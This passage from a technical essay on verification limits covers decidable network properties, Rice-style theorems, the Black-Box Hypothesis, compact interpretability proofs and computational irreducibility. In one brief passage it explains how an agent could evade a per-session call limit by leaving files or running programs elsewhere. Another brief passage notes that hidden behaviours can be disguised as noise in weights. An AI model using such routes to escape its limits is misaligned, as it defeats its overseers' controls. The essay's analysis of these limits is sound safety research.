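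Isac and colleagues proved that Tarski's question is equivalent to asking whether one can decide linear properties of networks that use ReLU, the sigmoid, tanh, and NLReLU(x) = ln(ReLU(x) + 1). One direction is simple, because we can replace every sigmoid equation y = σ(x) in a verification problem with (e^x + 1) · y = e^x, which is the kind of statement Tarski asked about.

For the other direction, they express the logarithm with the networks' own functions. If x is between 0 and 1, then

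> ln x = σ⁻¹(x) − 2 tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x)

A specification can express the inverse σ⁻¹(x) by introducing a number a such that σ(a) = x. Networks of this type can multiply a variable only by a fixed weight, but logarithms make it possible to multiply two variables, because ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. With products and logarithms available, a theorem by Macintyre and Wilkie extends the result to all of Tarski's statements.

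This direction needs NLReLU, which developers rarely use. So even if the answer to Tarski's question is no, verification might still be decidable for networks that use only more common activation functions. *Verisig* (2018) shows that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer, under mild assumptions about their weights. For deeper networks, it is decidable if one relaxes all the constraints by a small fixed amount.

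This open problem does not affect a network on a real computer. Such a network has finitely many inputs and only approximates the exponential function, so `meets` works for it too.

### A network in a loop

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one piece of advice at a time. In flight, the aircraft moves, the network receives new data, and its next advice depends partly on its last. Even if each piece of advice is acceptable, a sequence of them might still lead to a collision. Ruling out such sequences requires a model of how aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that to later work.

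If the loop also has unlimited memory, undecidability returns. Consider this program, in which `network` is a feedforward network:

```python
def run_agent(network, memory):
    state, position = "A", 0
    while state != "halt":
        symbol = memory.read(position)
        symbol, move, state = network(state, symbol)
        memory.write(position, symbol)
        position = position + move
```

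`run_agent` is a Turing machine whose table of rules is the network. A small ReLU network can compute any finite table, including the one for Antihydra, the six-state machine from the previous section. Antihydra's table has 12 entries, so any input–output property of the network that computes it can be verified by checking 12 cases. Yet nobody knows whether `run_agent` ever stops when it starts with this network and a blank memory.

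The network could also contain the rules of a universal machine, which can simulate any Turing machine whose description is in its memory at the start. Then no algorithm can decide, for every starting memory, whether the agent will ever stop or ever write a given word. The network stays the same, but the unlimited memory can start with infinitely many different contents, and each one gives a new question to decide.

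AI agents built on language models have a similar structure. The model reads text and outputs a command, other software carries out the command, and the model reads the result. Each call to the model has a limited input, but the agent can save notes in files, search them later and run programs it has written, so there may be no fixed limit on how much it stores or how long it continues.

One can still prove that a particular controller keeps its system within a set of safe states, using the same method as the closed sets in the busy beaver proof. Each condition in such a proof concerns at most one step, so a network verifier can check it. VNN-COMP includes 12 cases of this kind, from control problems with two to six variables. Three tools settled all 12, proving six and refuting six. Like the seL4 proof, each result depends on a model, here of how the controlled system moves.

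### What a limit on time or memory restores

If we limit the number of calls, the loop becomes a finite calculation, and its behaviour up to that limit is decidable. We can write it as one long feedforward network, with a copy of the original network for each call and a model of the surroundings between copies. For 100 ACAS Xu calls, this network has 30,000 ReLU units, not counting the model. In the worst case, a verifier has to consider 2^30,000 combinations of active and inactive units, a number with 9,031 digits.

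A memory limit also makes the behaviour of a deterministic agent decidable if the agent receives no new input, even without a time limit, for the reason given in the first section. But with one gigabyte of memory, the number of possible states has about 2.4 billion digits. Smaller limits reduce the worst case, although for some questions provably no general method is much faster than running the system up to its limit, as the section on computational irreducibility explains.

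A limit of 100 calls also prevents an agent from completing a task that takes 101, and stopping halfway may cause damage. An aircraft, for example, cannot stop in mid-air when its controller runs out of time. The designers therefore have to specify a safe way to stop and verify that too. The same requirement applies to the proposal to build AI systems that always halt, which a later section discusses.

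Finally, the limit must cover everything the agent can use. Suppose each session is limited to 100 calls, but the agent can leave files for its next session. It can then continue a calculation across sessions, with no limit on the total number of calls. The calculation is also unlimited if the agent can start a program on another computer where the limit doesn't apply. A proof about the limited session is still correct, but it doesn't cover later sessions or other computers.

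## What inspecting a network's weights can add

Rice's theorem covers only extensional properties, and someone who has a network's weights can examine much more than its outputs. Access to the weights does not by itself avoid undecidability, because the verifier in the theorem also has the full text of every program it checks. The weights help when a verifier can use them to answer an easier question that settles the original one.

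### Checking weights instead of behaviour

Suppose a bank uses a feedforward network to score loan applicants, and wants the network to be monotone in income, meaning that a higher income never lowers the score if the other inputs stay the same. Compare three statements about this network:

| Statement | Type | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| It has 300 units | intensional | count them |
| It is monotone in income | extensional | compare the scores for all pairs of inputs that differ only in income |
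| No weight is negative, and no activation function ever decreases | intensional | read each weight once |

The third statement implies the second. No weight is negative, so if income rises, no weighted sum in the first layer can fall. The outputs of the activation functions can't fall either, so neither can any sum in the second layer, and so on up to the score. Checking the weights takes one pass through the network, however many possible applicants there are.

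The converse is false, because the network y = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) never decreases but has two negative weights. No ReLU network without negative weights computes the same function. The slope of such a network's output never falls as an input grows, but the slope of y falls from 1 to 0 at x = 1. A bank that trains only ReLU networks without negative weights therefore cannot use some monotone functions.

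The weight check is a sound verifier that raises false alarms, like the static analysers in an earlier section. Even a network that passes has equivalent networks that fail. For example, adding ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) to the output changes no score but introduces a negative weight.

### An intensional property that is undecidable

Counting units and reading weights are easy, but other intensional properties are undecidable. Take the question whether a program ever writes the word ATTACK to its working memory. A program that returns OK at once computes the same function as one that stores ATTACK in a variable, deletes it and then returns OK. The property is therefore intensional, and Rice's theorem does not apply. Yet for any program `a` and input `i` we can write

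```python
def t(x):
    run_dotted(a, i)      # run a on i, storing a dot after every letter
    note = "ATTACK"
    return "OK"
```

The dots prevent `a` from storing the word ATTACK while it runs, so `t` writes ATTACK to its memory exactly when `a` halts on `i`. Whether `t` ever writes it is therefore undecidable. Whether an AI agent with unlimited memory will ever write a password into its notes is the same kind of question.

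The section on viruses made changes to files extensional by counting the computer's storage as output. Rice's theorem cannot be extended to all intensional properties in the same way, by counting everything that happens during a run as output. If the output includes the number of steps, then the property "halts on the input 0 within 1,000 steps" depends only on the output. Some programs have this property and others lack it, but anyone can decide it by running the program for 1,000 steps. A version of Rice's theorem for intensional properties needs conditions that exclude such detailed descriptions of a run.

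### Rice theorems for intensional properties

Asperti proved a theorem of this kind in *The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem* (2008). He treated two programs as equivalent if they compute the same function and their running times (or memory use) grow at the same rate, ignoring constant factors. Under this definition, two versions of merge sort are equivalent, but merge sort and the slower insertion sort are not. He showed that if a set includes every program equivalent to any of its members, it is undecidable if it contains some programs but not all. The proof requires an interpreter that preserves both the function and the growth rate of every program it runs.

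Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, generalise this to other ways of sorting programs into equivalence classes. Suppose that a set contains every program equivalent to `p` and none equivalent to `q`. It may contain only part of any other class. To show that the set is undecidable, one needs a way of switching between `p` and `q`, for example

```python
def t(y):
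    r = run(x, 0)             # x is any program
    if r == 0:
        return p(y)
    if r == 1:
        return q(y)
    while True:
        pass
```

If `x` outputs 0 on the input 0, `t` must be equivalent to `p`, and if `x` outputs 1, `t` must be equivalent to `q`. An algorithm that decided the set could then distinguish programs that output 0 from programs that output 1, and would stop whatever `x` does. No algorithm can do this, because a program could apply the algorithm to its own text and output the opposite of the prediction.

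The condition holds for growth rates, because running `x` on 0 adds the same number of steps for every `y`. It fails for exact running times, because `t` takes longer than `p`. In its general form, the theorem requires that for any two programs `p` and `q` there be a computable method of turning numbers into programs. No decidable set of numbers may include every number that the method turns into an equivalent of `p` while excluding every number that it turns into an equivalent of `q`.

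Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, give conditions that are easier to check. They describe some aspect of each program's runs by a function, such as its running time on each input, and specify which of these functions count as equivalent. Their first theorem has two conditions:

- An algorithm can combine any programs `a` and `b` and any value x into one program whose description is equivalent to that of `a` with `b(x)` as its first input. In other words, the work of computing `b(x)` must not affect the description.
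- Some interpreter preserves the description of every program it runs, up to equivalence.

If both conditions hold, every set of programs that contains one whole equivalence class and no member of another is undecidable. The second theorem keeps the first condition but replaces the interpreter condition with two others. It must be possible to combine two programs into one that behaves like the first for one chosen value of an input, like the second for another value, and, for all other values, like a program that never halts. It must also be possible to add an unused input without changing the description.

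These conditions can depend on the type of computer. Single-tape Turing machines have an interpreter that preserves growth rates, but multi-tape machines seem not to have one.

It follows that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it sorts lists correctly in time proportional to n log n. Baldan and colleagues also apply their second theorem to the invariants that static analysers look for. Even if programs can only set variables to zero, copy them, add 1 and test whether two values are equal, no algorithm can decide, for every such program, whether a given non-trivial relation between its variables always holds at a given point.

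They also give an example in which the first condition fails: the number of different variables that a program uses on a given input. The condition implies that some program has a description equivalent to the nowhere-defined function, but the number of variables is defined even for a program that runs forever. Again, this does not make the question decidable. If `a` has N variables, let `t` use each of them once, then run `a` on `i`, and then use one new variable. `t` uses more than N variables exactly when `a` halts on `i`.

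The strongest consequence is that a sound verifier that always stops must raise false alarms for every function with the property it checks, as Baldan and colleagues show. The static analysis section showed only that it must raise infinitely many. Let V be such a verifier for a non-trivial extensional property. Because V is sound, it rejects every program that computes a function without the property. The set of programs that V rejects is also decidable, so by the theorem it contains at least one program from every equivalence class, and so one for every computable function. A warning from V therefore does not rule out any function, just as the weight check can reject a network that computes the same scores as one it accepts.

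### Reading a circuit or querying it

All these theorems concern Turing-complete languages. As the ACAS Xu section explained, every extensional property of a fixed-precision feedforward network that a computer can check is decidable. The advantage of having the weights is that they may save time. For example, someone who reads the program from the section on testing finds its secret string immediately, while someone who can only run the program will practically never find it. Theorists want to know whether reading the code gives a fast method that works for every program of a given size.

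A feedforward network with fixed precision can be rewritten as a Boolean circuit, which combines a fixed number of input bits through AND, OR and NOT gates. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues proposed a "scaled-down" Rice's theorem for such circuits in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2010), the full version of a 2001 conference paper. They conjectured that if a fast algorithm can decide an extensional property by reading the circuit, another fast algorithm can decide it by querying the circuit, knowing only its size. "Fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the circuit's size. Both algorithms may use random numbers and occasionally be wrong. The property "outputs 0 when all inputs are 0" fits the conjecture because a single query settles it.

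Barak and colleagues could not settle this conjecture, but they refuted a more general one, in which the algorithm has to be right only about circuits from a certain family. Their counterexample uses programs that reveal something when one of them reads another's text. The basic idea is this:

```python
def c(x):
    return beta if x == alpha else 0

def d(program):
    return output_within(program, alpha, limit) == beta
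```

Here `alpha` and `beta` are long random numbers, and `z` is a program that always returns 0. Suppose we are given `d` and either `c` or `z`, and have to determine which. If we have the programs' texts, however badly scrambled, we can run `d` on the text of the other program, and it returns True for `c` and False for `z`. We cannot tell which we have if we can only query the programs, because `c` returns 0 unless we guess `alpha`, and `d` returns False for any program we are likely to write.

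A circuit has inputs of fixed length, so `d`'s input may be too short to hold all of `c`. Barak and colleagues solve this by having `d` help evaluate `c` gate by gate on encrypted values. The encryption requires one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, so the refutation assumes that such functions exist. Most cryptography relies on the same assumption.

For some families of circuits, then, a verifier that reads the code can quickly answer an extensional question that a verifier limited to queries cannot. The refuted version is also closer to the situation of a developer, who needs to verify only the networks that a particular training method produces. But the circuits in the proof are artificial, and the result does not show that reading a trained network's weights would help in a similar way.

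### Why the original conjecture is hard to settle

Theorists now call the original conjecture the Black-Box Hypothesis. *Black-Box Hypotheses and Lower Bounds* (Chapman and Williams, 2021) describes it as a major open problem. Proving it would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is itself unproven. If P = NP, a fast algorithm could examine any circuit and determine whether it ever outputs 1. An algorithm that can only query the circuit may need up to 2^n queries for n input bits, because the circuit may output 1 on only one input.

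Disproving the hypothesis also seems hard, as *Does Looking Inside a Circuit Help?* (Impagliazzo, Kabanets and colleagues, 2017) shows. Suppose somebody found a fast way to tell, by inspecting a circuit, whether it outputs 1 on an odd number of inputs. This would refute the hypothesis, since someone who can only query the circuit would have to try every input. But it would also give a fast method for satisfiability, the problem of determining whether a circuit ever outputs 1. A known randomised procedure converts any circuit that outputs 1 on some input into one that, with reasonable probability, does so on exactly one input, and it converts a circuit that never outputs 1 into another that never does. The new method could then tell these two cases apart, since one is odd and zero is even.

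Impagliazzo and colleagues extend this argument to many other properties. It works whenever there is some function with a small circuit for which changing the output on any one of many inputs would change whether the function has the property. They conjecture that the Black-Box Hypothesis is false if and only if satisfiability has a fairly fast algorithm.

The ACAS Xu verifiers do not refute the hypothesis, because they are fast only on some networks and a counterexample would have to be fast on every circuit.

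Chapman and Williams proved the hypothesis for very weak analysts. These are circuits whose gates can have any number of inputs but whose depth is fixed, however long the text they read. The proof resembles that of Rice's theorem, with a hard calculation in place of the program that may not halt:

```python
def t(x):
    if number_of_ones(y) % 2 == 1:
        return good(x)
    return bad(x)
```

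To tell `good` from `bad`, an analyst would have to determine whether the row of bits `y` contains an odd number of 1s. Circuits of this type cannot do that unless they are enormous, so an analyst that is a smaller circuit of this type cannot decide any non-trivial extensional property of general circuits. Practical verifiers can count the 1s, so this result does not limit them.

### Compact proofs for small transformers

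Mechanistic interpretability means working out from a network's weights which algorithm it has learned. Even without a fast method for all networks, people can study one network this way and use what they learn to shorten a proof about it. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) did this for very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*.

The networks receive four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and have to return the largest. Each has a single layer and about 8,300 weights. The researchers trained 151 networks from different random starting points, and the networks answered 99.92% of inputs correctly on average. The researchers aimed to prove a lower bound on each network's accuracy over all 16.8 million possible inputs.

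The networks turned out to use a simple method. Attention, the part of a transformer that determines how much weight each input receives, increases by a factor of about 3.4 whenever a number increases by 1. The network then copies what it attends to. For the input 20, 37, 40, 38, attention is distributed roughly like this:

| Number | 20 | 37 | 38 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of attention | 0% | 2% | 8% | 90% |

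The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7, which affects the answer only if all four numbers are that small.

Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies. Each consists of a calculation on the weights and a general argument that its result never exceeds the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. These are four of the strategies, with average results for the 151 networks:

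| Strategy | Operations | Accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2^47, or 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Try only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2^25, or 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also treat much smaller numbers as a group | 2^21, or 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on sums | 2^21, or 2 million | 34.9% |

The second strategy uses the structure of attention. Suppose an input ends in 41 and has 50 as its largest number, with two places left to fill. Apart from the effect of order, the network scores 50 above a given wrong answer exactly when a certain sum, with one term for each input number, is positive. If the sum is positive with 12 in both free places and with 30 in both, it is also positive with 12 in one and 30 in the other, because it is then the average of the first two sums. So the proof does not need to check mixed cases. It accounts for order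 by assuming the worst order each time. Skipping mixed cases and reusing calculations cuts the number of operations by a factor of about four million compared with trying every input. The reduction would be larger for longer inputs, because each additional number multiplies the work of trying every input by more than 64.

The third strategy relies on the method the network learned. Numbers far below the largest receive almost no attention, so the proof assumes the worst case for all of them at once instead of treating each one separately.

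The difference between the last two rows comes from knowing which parts of a calculation vary. Suppose we need a lower limit for f + g, where both depend on y:

| | f | g |
|---|---|---|
| y = 0 | at least 0 | between 9 and 11 |
| y = 1 | at least 10 | between −1 and 1 |

Adding the smallest f and the smallest g gives a lower bound of −1, but these occur at different values of y. If we first add the average of g for each y, which is 10 or 0, to f, the sum is at least 10. The remaining variation in g can lower this by at most 1, so the lower bound becomes 9. This takes little extra work, but it is effective only if g depends mainly on y. The researchers knew from studying the networks which parts to treat this way, and doing so doubled the accuracy they could prove.

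Testing would give a better figure for average accuracy with much less computation. Finding eight mistakes in 10,000 random inputs is enough to conclude with 95% confidence that the accuracy is above 99.8%. A proof does not depend on which inputs happen to be sampled, but a proved accuracy of 95.3% still allows mistakes on about 790,000 inputs, without identifying them. For this task, the proofs are more useful for showing that understanding a network can shorten a proof than as a guarantee about the network.

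### Explanations and unexplained errors

Compact proofs can also test explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a verifier that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation of how the network works, and returns a guaranteed minimum performance. A good explanation lets the verifier guarantee a high minimum with little computation. As with a proposed loop invariant, the guarantee is still sound if the explanation is wrong, but the minimum will be low or take a lot of computation.

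Finding the explanation may itself take too much computation. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) studies this problem for "circuits", the parts of a network that are responsible for particular behaviours.

Gross and colleagues encountered another obstacle, which they expect to get worse in larger networks. An explanation describes a network only approximately, so a proof has to allow for the worst effect of whatever the explanation leaves out, and these allowances add up. In their network, the matrix that determines attention is almost exactly as simple as the explanation implies, with a main component about 620 times as strong as the next. But this matrix is a product of several others. When the researchers simplified each factor separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, the upper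 bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, and the proof established nothing useful about accuracy.

They suggest estimating what typically happens instead of assuming the worst. Christiano, Neyman and Xu of the Alignment Research Center, which funded the work on compact proofs, had proposed a basis for such estimates in *Formalizing the Presumption of Independence* (2022). The idea is to treat quantities as independent unless there is a known reason they are related. For example, 100 errors of 0.01 each can add up to 1 in the worst case. If their signs are random and independent, the sum will typically be about 0.1 in size.

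An estimate of this kind is not a proof, just as the probability calculation for Antihydra does not prove that the machine runs forever. Both assume independence, but the errors in a trained network may be related in a way nobody has noticed. The assumption is particularly unsafe if someone has hidden a behaviour in the network, because that person wants others to mistake the resulting structure in the weights for noise.

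## Undecidability, chaos and computational irreducibility

A proof about a network's weights can save the work of running the network on every input. Some writers doubt that anyone can save such work when a system is complex, and they cite undecidability, chaos and computational irreducibility as if these were the same obstacle. This table separates them, along with a fourth idea that often gets mixed in:

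| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undecidable | No algorithm answers every instance of the question | Whether the cellular automaton Rule 110 ever produces a given pattern |
| Chaotic | Small errors in the starting state grow exponentially | The logistic map |
| Computationally irreducible | No method is much faster than running the system step by step | Whether a given program halts within n steps |
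| Unpredictable by a given observer | The observer lacks the information or the time to predict the outcome | A program that returns a secret number |

The last example could be as simple as this:

```python
def reveal(n):
    return 8305512947      # only the author knows this number
```

Someone who cannot see the code cannot predict the first output, even though the program is not chaotic, runs in one step, and is perfectly predictable to anyone who reads it.

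### The logistic map and Rule 110

The logistic map turns a number x between 0 and 1 into 4x(1 − x), then does the same with the result, and so on. If we write x as sin²(πθ), each step simply doubles θ. Only the fractional part of θ matters, so in binary each step moves the digits one place to the left and drops the first:

> 0.1011001… → 0.011001… → 0.11001…

An error in the thirtieth digit reaches the first place after 29 steps. Predicting the map 1,000 steps ahead requires a little over 1,000 binary digits of θ, or about 300 decimal digits. A 64-bit floating-point number holds only 53 binary digits, so a computer using such numbers loses track of the true sequence after about fifty steps.

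This is chaos, but precision is lost at a known rate, and someone who has the digits needs almost no calculation, because the digits from place t + 1 onwards give the state after t steps. If θ is exactly 1/5, x alternates forever between about 0.3455 and 0.9045, so after a million steps it is back at its starting value. The sequence eventually repeats whenever θ is a fraction, so long-run questions about these starting points are decidable.

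Rule 110 is a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change at the same time according to a fixed rule. Each cell contains 0 or 1, and its next value depends on itself and its two neighbours:

```python
def rule_110(left, cell, right):
    if left == cell == right == 1:
        return 0
    return 1 if cell == 1 or right == 1 else 0
```

Rule 110 is one of the 256 elementary cellular automata, in which every cell contains either 0 or 1. This means we can know the starting row without measurement error and calculate the next thousand rows exactly. But Matthew Cook proved that Rule 110 is Turing-complete, meaning that it can carry out any program if given a suitable starting row, so no algorithm can decide, for every starting row with a finite description, whether a given pattern will ever appear.

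### Moore's systems with exact starting points

The logistic map works with continuous quantities and Rule 110 with separate cells, but undecidability can arise in both kinds of system. Moore (1990), in *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, showed that questions about a point moving around a square can be undecidable.

His method is to store the tape of a Turing machine in the point's two coordinates. Cut the tape at the machine's head. The cells from the head rightwards give the binary digits of x, and the cells to the left of the head, read backwards, give the digits of y. Suppose that x is 0.11 and y is 0.01 in binary, or 3/4 and 1/4. If the head moves one cell to the right, the first digit of x becomes the first digit of y:

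| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Before the move | 0.11 = 3/4 | 0.01 = 1/4 |
| After the move | 0.1 = 1/2 | 0.101 = 5/8 |

The move doubles x and drops the whole part, then halves y and adds 1/2 if the dropped part was 1. Writing a new symbol under the head adds 1/2 to x or subtracts 1/2 from it. The machine's internal state takes up a few extra digits. So each step stretches, squeezes and shifts a few rectangular blocks of the square, and a short list of these operations describes the whole system.

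The machine halts when the point enters a particular region. If the tape contains only finitely many 1s, both coordinates have finitely many binary digits, so we can write down the starting point exactly. But no algorithm can decide for every such point whether it will ever enter the region, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. Moore shows that it is also undecidable whether a point ever returns to where it started, and whether the system is chaotic.

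Errors can grow more slowly here than in the logistic map. A difference in x doubles when the head moves right and halves when it moves left. In an example Moore simulated, the total shift after t steps grew roughly like the square root of t, so the distance between nearby points grew more slowly than exponentially. He calls the system's unpredictability "qualitatively stronger" than chaos because better measurements do not remove it.

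However, undecidability and sensitivity to errors are not completely independent. Delvenne, Kürka and Blondel propose a general definition of a universal system, one that can carry out any computation, in *Decidability and Universality in Symbolic Dynamical Systems*. Under their definition, every universal system has at least one point where it is sensitive to tiny changes. They also construct a system that is both universal and chaotic.

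Moore describes how a particle bouncing between finitely many mirrors, some of them parabolic, could behave like his map. *Looking at Euler flows through a contact mirror* (2021) uses his construction to study undecidability in the flow of idealised fluids. But a real particle's position could not store much of a tape. If the square is one metre wide, the hundredth binary digit of x corresponds to a distance of about 8 × 10^−31 metres, far smaller than a proton, so even a tiny disturbance would overwrite it.

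Moore concedes that his systems are somewhat contrived. In a lecture for Complexity Explorer, he suggests that many natural systems may be too complicated for any algorithm to predict, but also too messy for anyone to build a computer out of them. It would then be hard to prove that they are unpredictable, because the usual proof builds a computer out of the system and reduces the halting problem to predicting its behavior.

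### No general shortcut for n steps

All these undecidable questions concern behavior over unlimited time. Whether a program halts within n steps can be decided by running it for n steps. The remaining question is whether some method could give the answer much sooner.

Suppose that `fast(p, x, n)` always answers correctly whether program `p` halts on input `x` within `n` steps, and that it takes at most n/2 steps whenever `p` and `x` are short compared with n. Pick a large `n` and write

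```python
def q(p):
    if fast(p, p, n):
        while True:
            pass
    return 0
```

`fast` gives the wrong answer when `q` runs on its own text, which is short compared with `n`. If `fast` returns True, `q` loops forever, so it does not halt within `n` steps. If `fast` returns False, `q` halts a few steps later, long before step `n`. Therefore `fast` cannot exist.

This is the proof that halting is undecidable, with a time limit added. A loop of `n` rounds can replace the endless one, so the proof doesn't need infinite time or memory, and the bound applies to any ordinary computer large enough to run `q`. The same argument covers other behaviour, such as whether a program outputs ATTACK within `n` steps. If `q` returns OK when a supposed shortcut predicts ATTACK, and ATTACK otherwise, it follows that no general method can answer that question in much less than `n` steps.

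*Why Writing Correct Software Is Hard* traces results of this type to a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, which founded the theory of computational complexity. It sums up the argument as a rule that one cannot know what a program will do faster than by running it. This is true only of a method that has to work for all programs. Many individual programs have enormous shortcuts:

```python
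def total(n):
    s = 0
    for k in range(n + 1):
        s = s + k
    return s
```

This loop takes n + 1 rounds, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives the same result directly, and some compilers substitute it automatically. As with Rice's theorem, which program a shortcut fails on depends on the shortcut.

The bound also doesn't immediately show that a particular system such as Rule 110 is irreducible. Rule 110 can imitate every program, but it may take many steps to imitate each step of the program. Suppose it took n² steps to imitate n, ignoring the time needed to translate the program into a starting row. A method that predicted a trillion steps of Rule 110 in 16 million steps would then be a very large shortcut without contradicting the bound, which would only rule out methods that took far fewer than a million.

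For some families of systems, theorists can say exactly which ones are easy to predict. Buss, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis (1991), in *On the predictability of coupled automata*, studied collections of identical simple machines under a common control rule. They showed that a collection's behavior is easy to predict if permuting the machines' possible states leaves the rule unchanged, and hard to predict otherwise. They also showed that it is undecidable whether a given rule has this symmetry.

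### Wolfram's claim

The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" in the 1980s. His claim goes much further than the bound above. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, he argues that nobody can expect to systematically jump ahead of a complex system's behaviour, "with AI or otherwise". He bases this on what he calls the Principle of Computational Equivalence. A complex system computes its own behaviour, and according to the principle, a predictor's computation is at most as sophisticated as the system's. Wolfram does allow for pockets of reducibility, where shortcuts exist, and he uses them to explain why science is possible.

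This is a hypothesis, which Wolfram supports mainly with computer experiments. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* calls the definition of irreducibility "somewhat loose", because it is not always clear how to compare running times on different kinds of computer. Nobody has proved Wolfram's claim from the bound on step-limited halting. That bound applies to methods that must handle every program, whereas his claim is about most individual systems that look complicated.

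Wolfram applies the idea to AI in Reason's *Stephen Wolfram on the Powerful Unpredictability of AI*, where he argues that language turned out to be easier to predict than people had thought, but that scientific problems often require one to "explicitly run the rules". He adds in *Future of Science Technology QA October 31 2025 Transcript* (2025) that language models, like people, cannot run code unaided and have to call an external tool.

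The bound partly supports this last point. A network that uses a fixed amount of computation for each answer cannot be right about every program that runs for much longer than that. A model that writes out intermediate steps can trace a program further, but it then performs much of the computation needed to run the program.

Wolfram (2023), in *Will AIs Take All Our Jobs and End Human History—or Not?*, also gives irreducibility as a reason the future of AI is hard to forecast. In an interview quoted in *Steven Wolfram on AI Alignment*, the podcast host Joe Walker asked him whether irreducibility must imply that a mathematical definition of alignment is impossible. Wolfram answered yes, and explained that people do not agree on what they want AI systems to be like. If we ask for systems that behave as people do, others will object that people have all kinds of problems.

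That may be a good reason to doubt that anyone will find such a definition, but it has nothing to do with irreducibility. A property such as "halts on every input" can have an exact definition and still be very hard to check. Conversely, people could disagree about what they want from a system even if they can predict its every action.

### Coarse-graining

Israeli and Goldenfeld investigated how much one can predict about cellular automata by asking for less detail. They divided the row into blocks of N cells, summarised each block as a single new cell, and looked for a rule for the new cells that agrees with the original rule. Agreement means that, for every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then summarising the row gives exactly the same result as summarising first and running the new rule for one step.

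One of their examples is Rule 146, which produces patterns that look random. Under this rule, a cell becomes 1 if it and both neighbours are 1, or if it is 0 and exactly one neighbour is 1. If we summarise each block of three cells as 1 when it is 111 and as 0 otherwise, the summary follows Rule 128, under which a cell becomes 1 only if it and both neighbours are 1.

We can see why by working backwards. Under Rule 146, three 1s in a row can only come from five 1s in a row one step earlier. Those five can only come from seven, and those seven from nine, which fill the block and its two neighbours.

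This gives a large shortcut. After a million steps, three neighbouring cells are all 1 if and only if the 2,000,003 cells centred on them were all 1 at the start. One can check this by reading the starting row once, without calculating the rows in between. Replacing a block 000 with 010 may change the detailed pattern over an ever larger area, but the summary stays the same.

In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004), Israeli and Goldenfeld report coarse-graining 240 of the 256 elementary cellular automata. The exceptions were Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their equivalents under swapping left and right or 0 and 1. In their longer paper, they suspect that they lacked the computing power to coarse-grain these rules, and argue that almost every cellular automaton has a coarse-grained description if the blocks are large enough.

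Such descriptions can be hard to find. There are 128 possible blocks of seven cells, so there are about 3.4 × 10^38 ways to summarise every block as 0 or 1. Song and Grochow (2020), in *An Improved Algorithm for Coarse-Graining Cellular Automata*, avoided trying them all by assigning values one at a time and backtracking as soon as a contradiction appeared. They found 56 new transitions between elementary rules using blocks of five or six cells, but none using blocks of seven.

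Some of the 240 rules turn into rules of similar complexity, and others lose only a few details, so the figure does not mean that 240 rules become easy to predict. When Israeli and Goldenfeld wrote their first paper, Rule 110 was the only elementary rule they considered proven irreducible. It has a simple but trivial summary. Rule 110 never produces the pattern 01010, so that pattern can appear only in the starting row. If we summarise 01010 as 1 and every other block of five cells as 0, all later rows consist of 0s.

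The statement "The pattern 01010 never appears after the starting row" is almost worthless as a prediction, but it has the form of a safety guarantee. It holds for every starting row and for all time. To prove it, one only has to apply the rule to each of the 128 possible rows of seven cells and check that none gives 01010. The proof works even though other questions about the same automaton are undecidable.

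A coarse description is useful for verification only if it includes whatever could do harm. For example, if a single 1 in the wrong place is dangerous, the coarse description of Rule 146 does not show it.

### An exchange on LessWrong

In *Intuitive self-models 3. The Active Self*, a 2024 post about free will on the forum LessWrong, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes conflated Rice's theorem with computational irreducibility. He wrote that, by Rice's theorem, the only way to find out with certainty what most algorithms will do is to run them step by step.

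A commenter with a doctorate in programming languages objected that the theorem implies only that every checker fails on some program, and is not a claim about most algorithms.

The commenter illustrated this with a real mouse called Crumbs and the question whether it would walk into a humane trap. Unlike the program in the proof, Crumbs does not know which checker anyone has written and probably cannot emulate Python. People also want to know what the mouse will do today or this year, not over an infinite future, and the question is decidable with such a time limit.

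Byrnes first corrected the sentence but still thought the two ideas might be the same. After reading more about irreducibility, he agreed they were quite different, deleted every mention of Rice's theorem, and added a link to a short proof that irreducible programs exist.

The commenter was right about the theorem, but a time limit removes only the undecidability. Running the program up to the limit may still take far too long, and the bound on step-limited halting shows that no general method avoids this. For a mouse, running the program would mean simulating its brain. The commenter agreed that for complex algorithms, such as those in brains, there is no shortcut that avoids running any of the steps.

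The current version of the post makes a narrower claim, that the only reliable way to find out what a human decision process will produce is to run it. Byrnes argues in a footnote that if there were a shortcut, the brain would use it. This is plausible but not conclusive, because a shortcut could exist that evolution did not find, just as programmers often use a slow method when a faster one exists. The same footnote adds that confident predictions are still possible in particular cases. Byrnes is almost certain, for instance, that his readers will not choose to stab themselves in the eye with a pen.

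### Predicting a chess engine and bounding its moves

Byrnes also discusses cases where we can predict an outcome better than the path to it. Someone watching a person drink coffee cannot predict each hand movement, but expects the cup to reach the mouth.

A chess engine is similar. Anyone who could predict every move of an engine that plays better than all humans could play equally well by making the predicted moves. So human players cannot do this in their heads, although they can be confident that the engine will beat a beginner. That confidence comes from experience and is not a proof. But it is easy to prove that the engine's moves are legal if we put a small program around it:

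```python
def play(position):
    legal = legal_moves(position)               # never empty while the game is on
    move = run_with_time_limit(engine, position)
    if move in legal:
        return move
    return legal[0]
```

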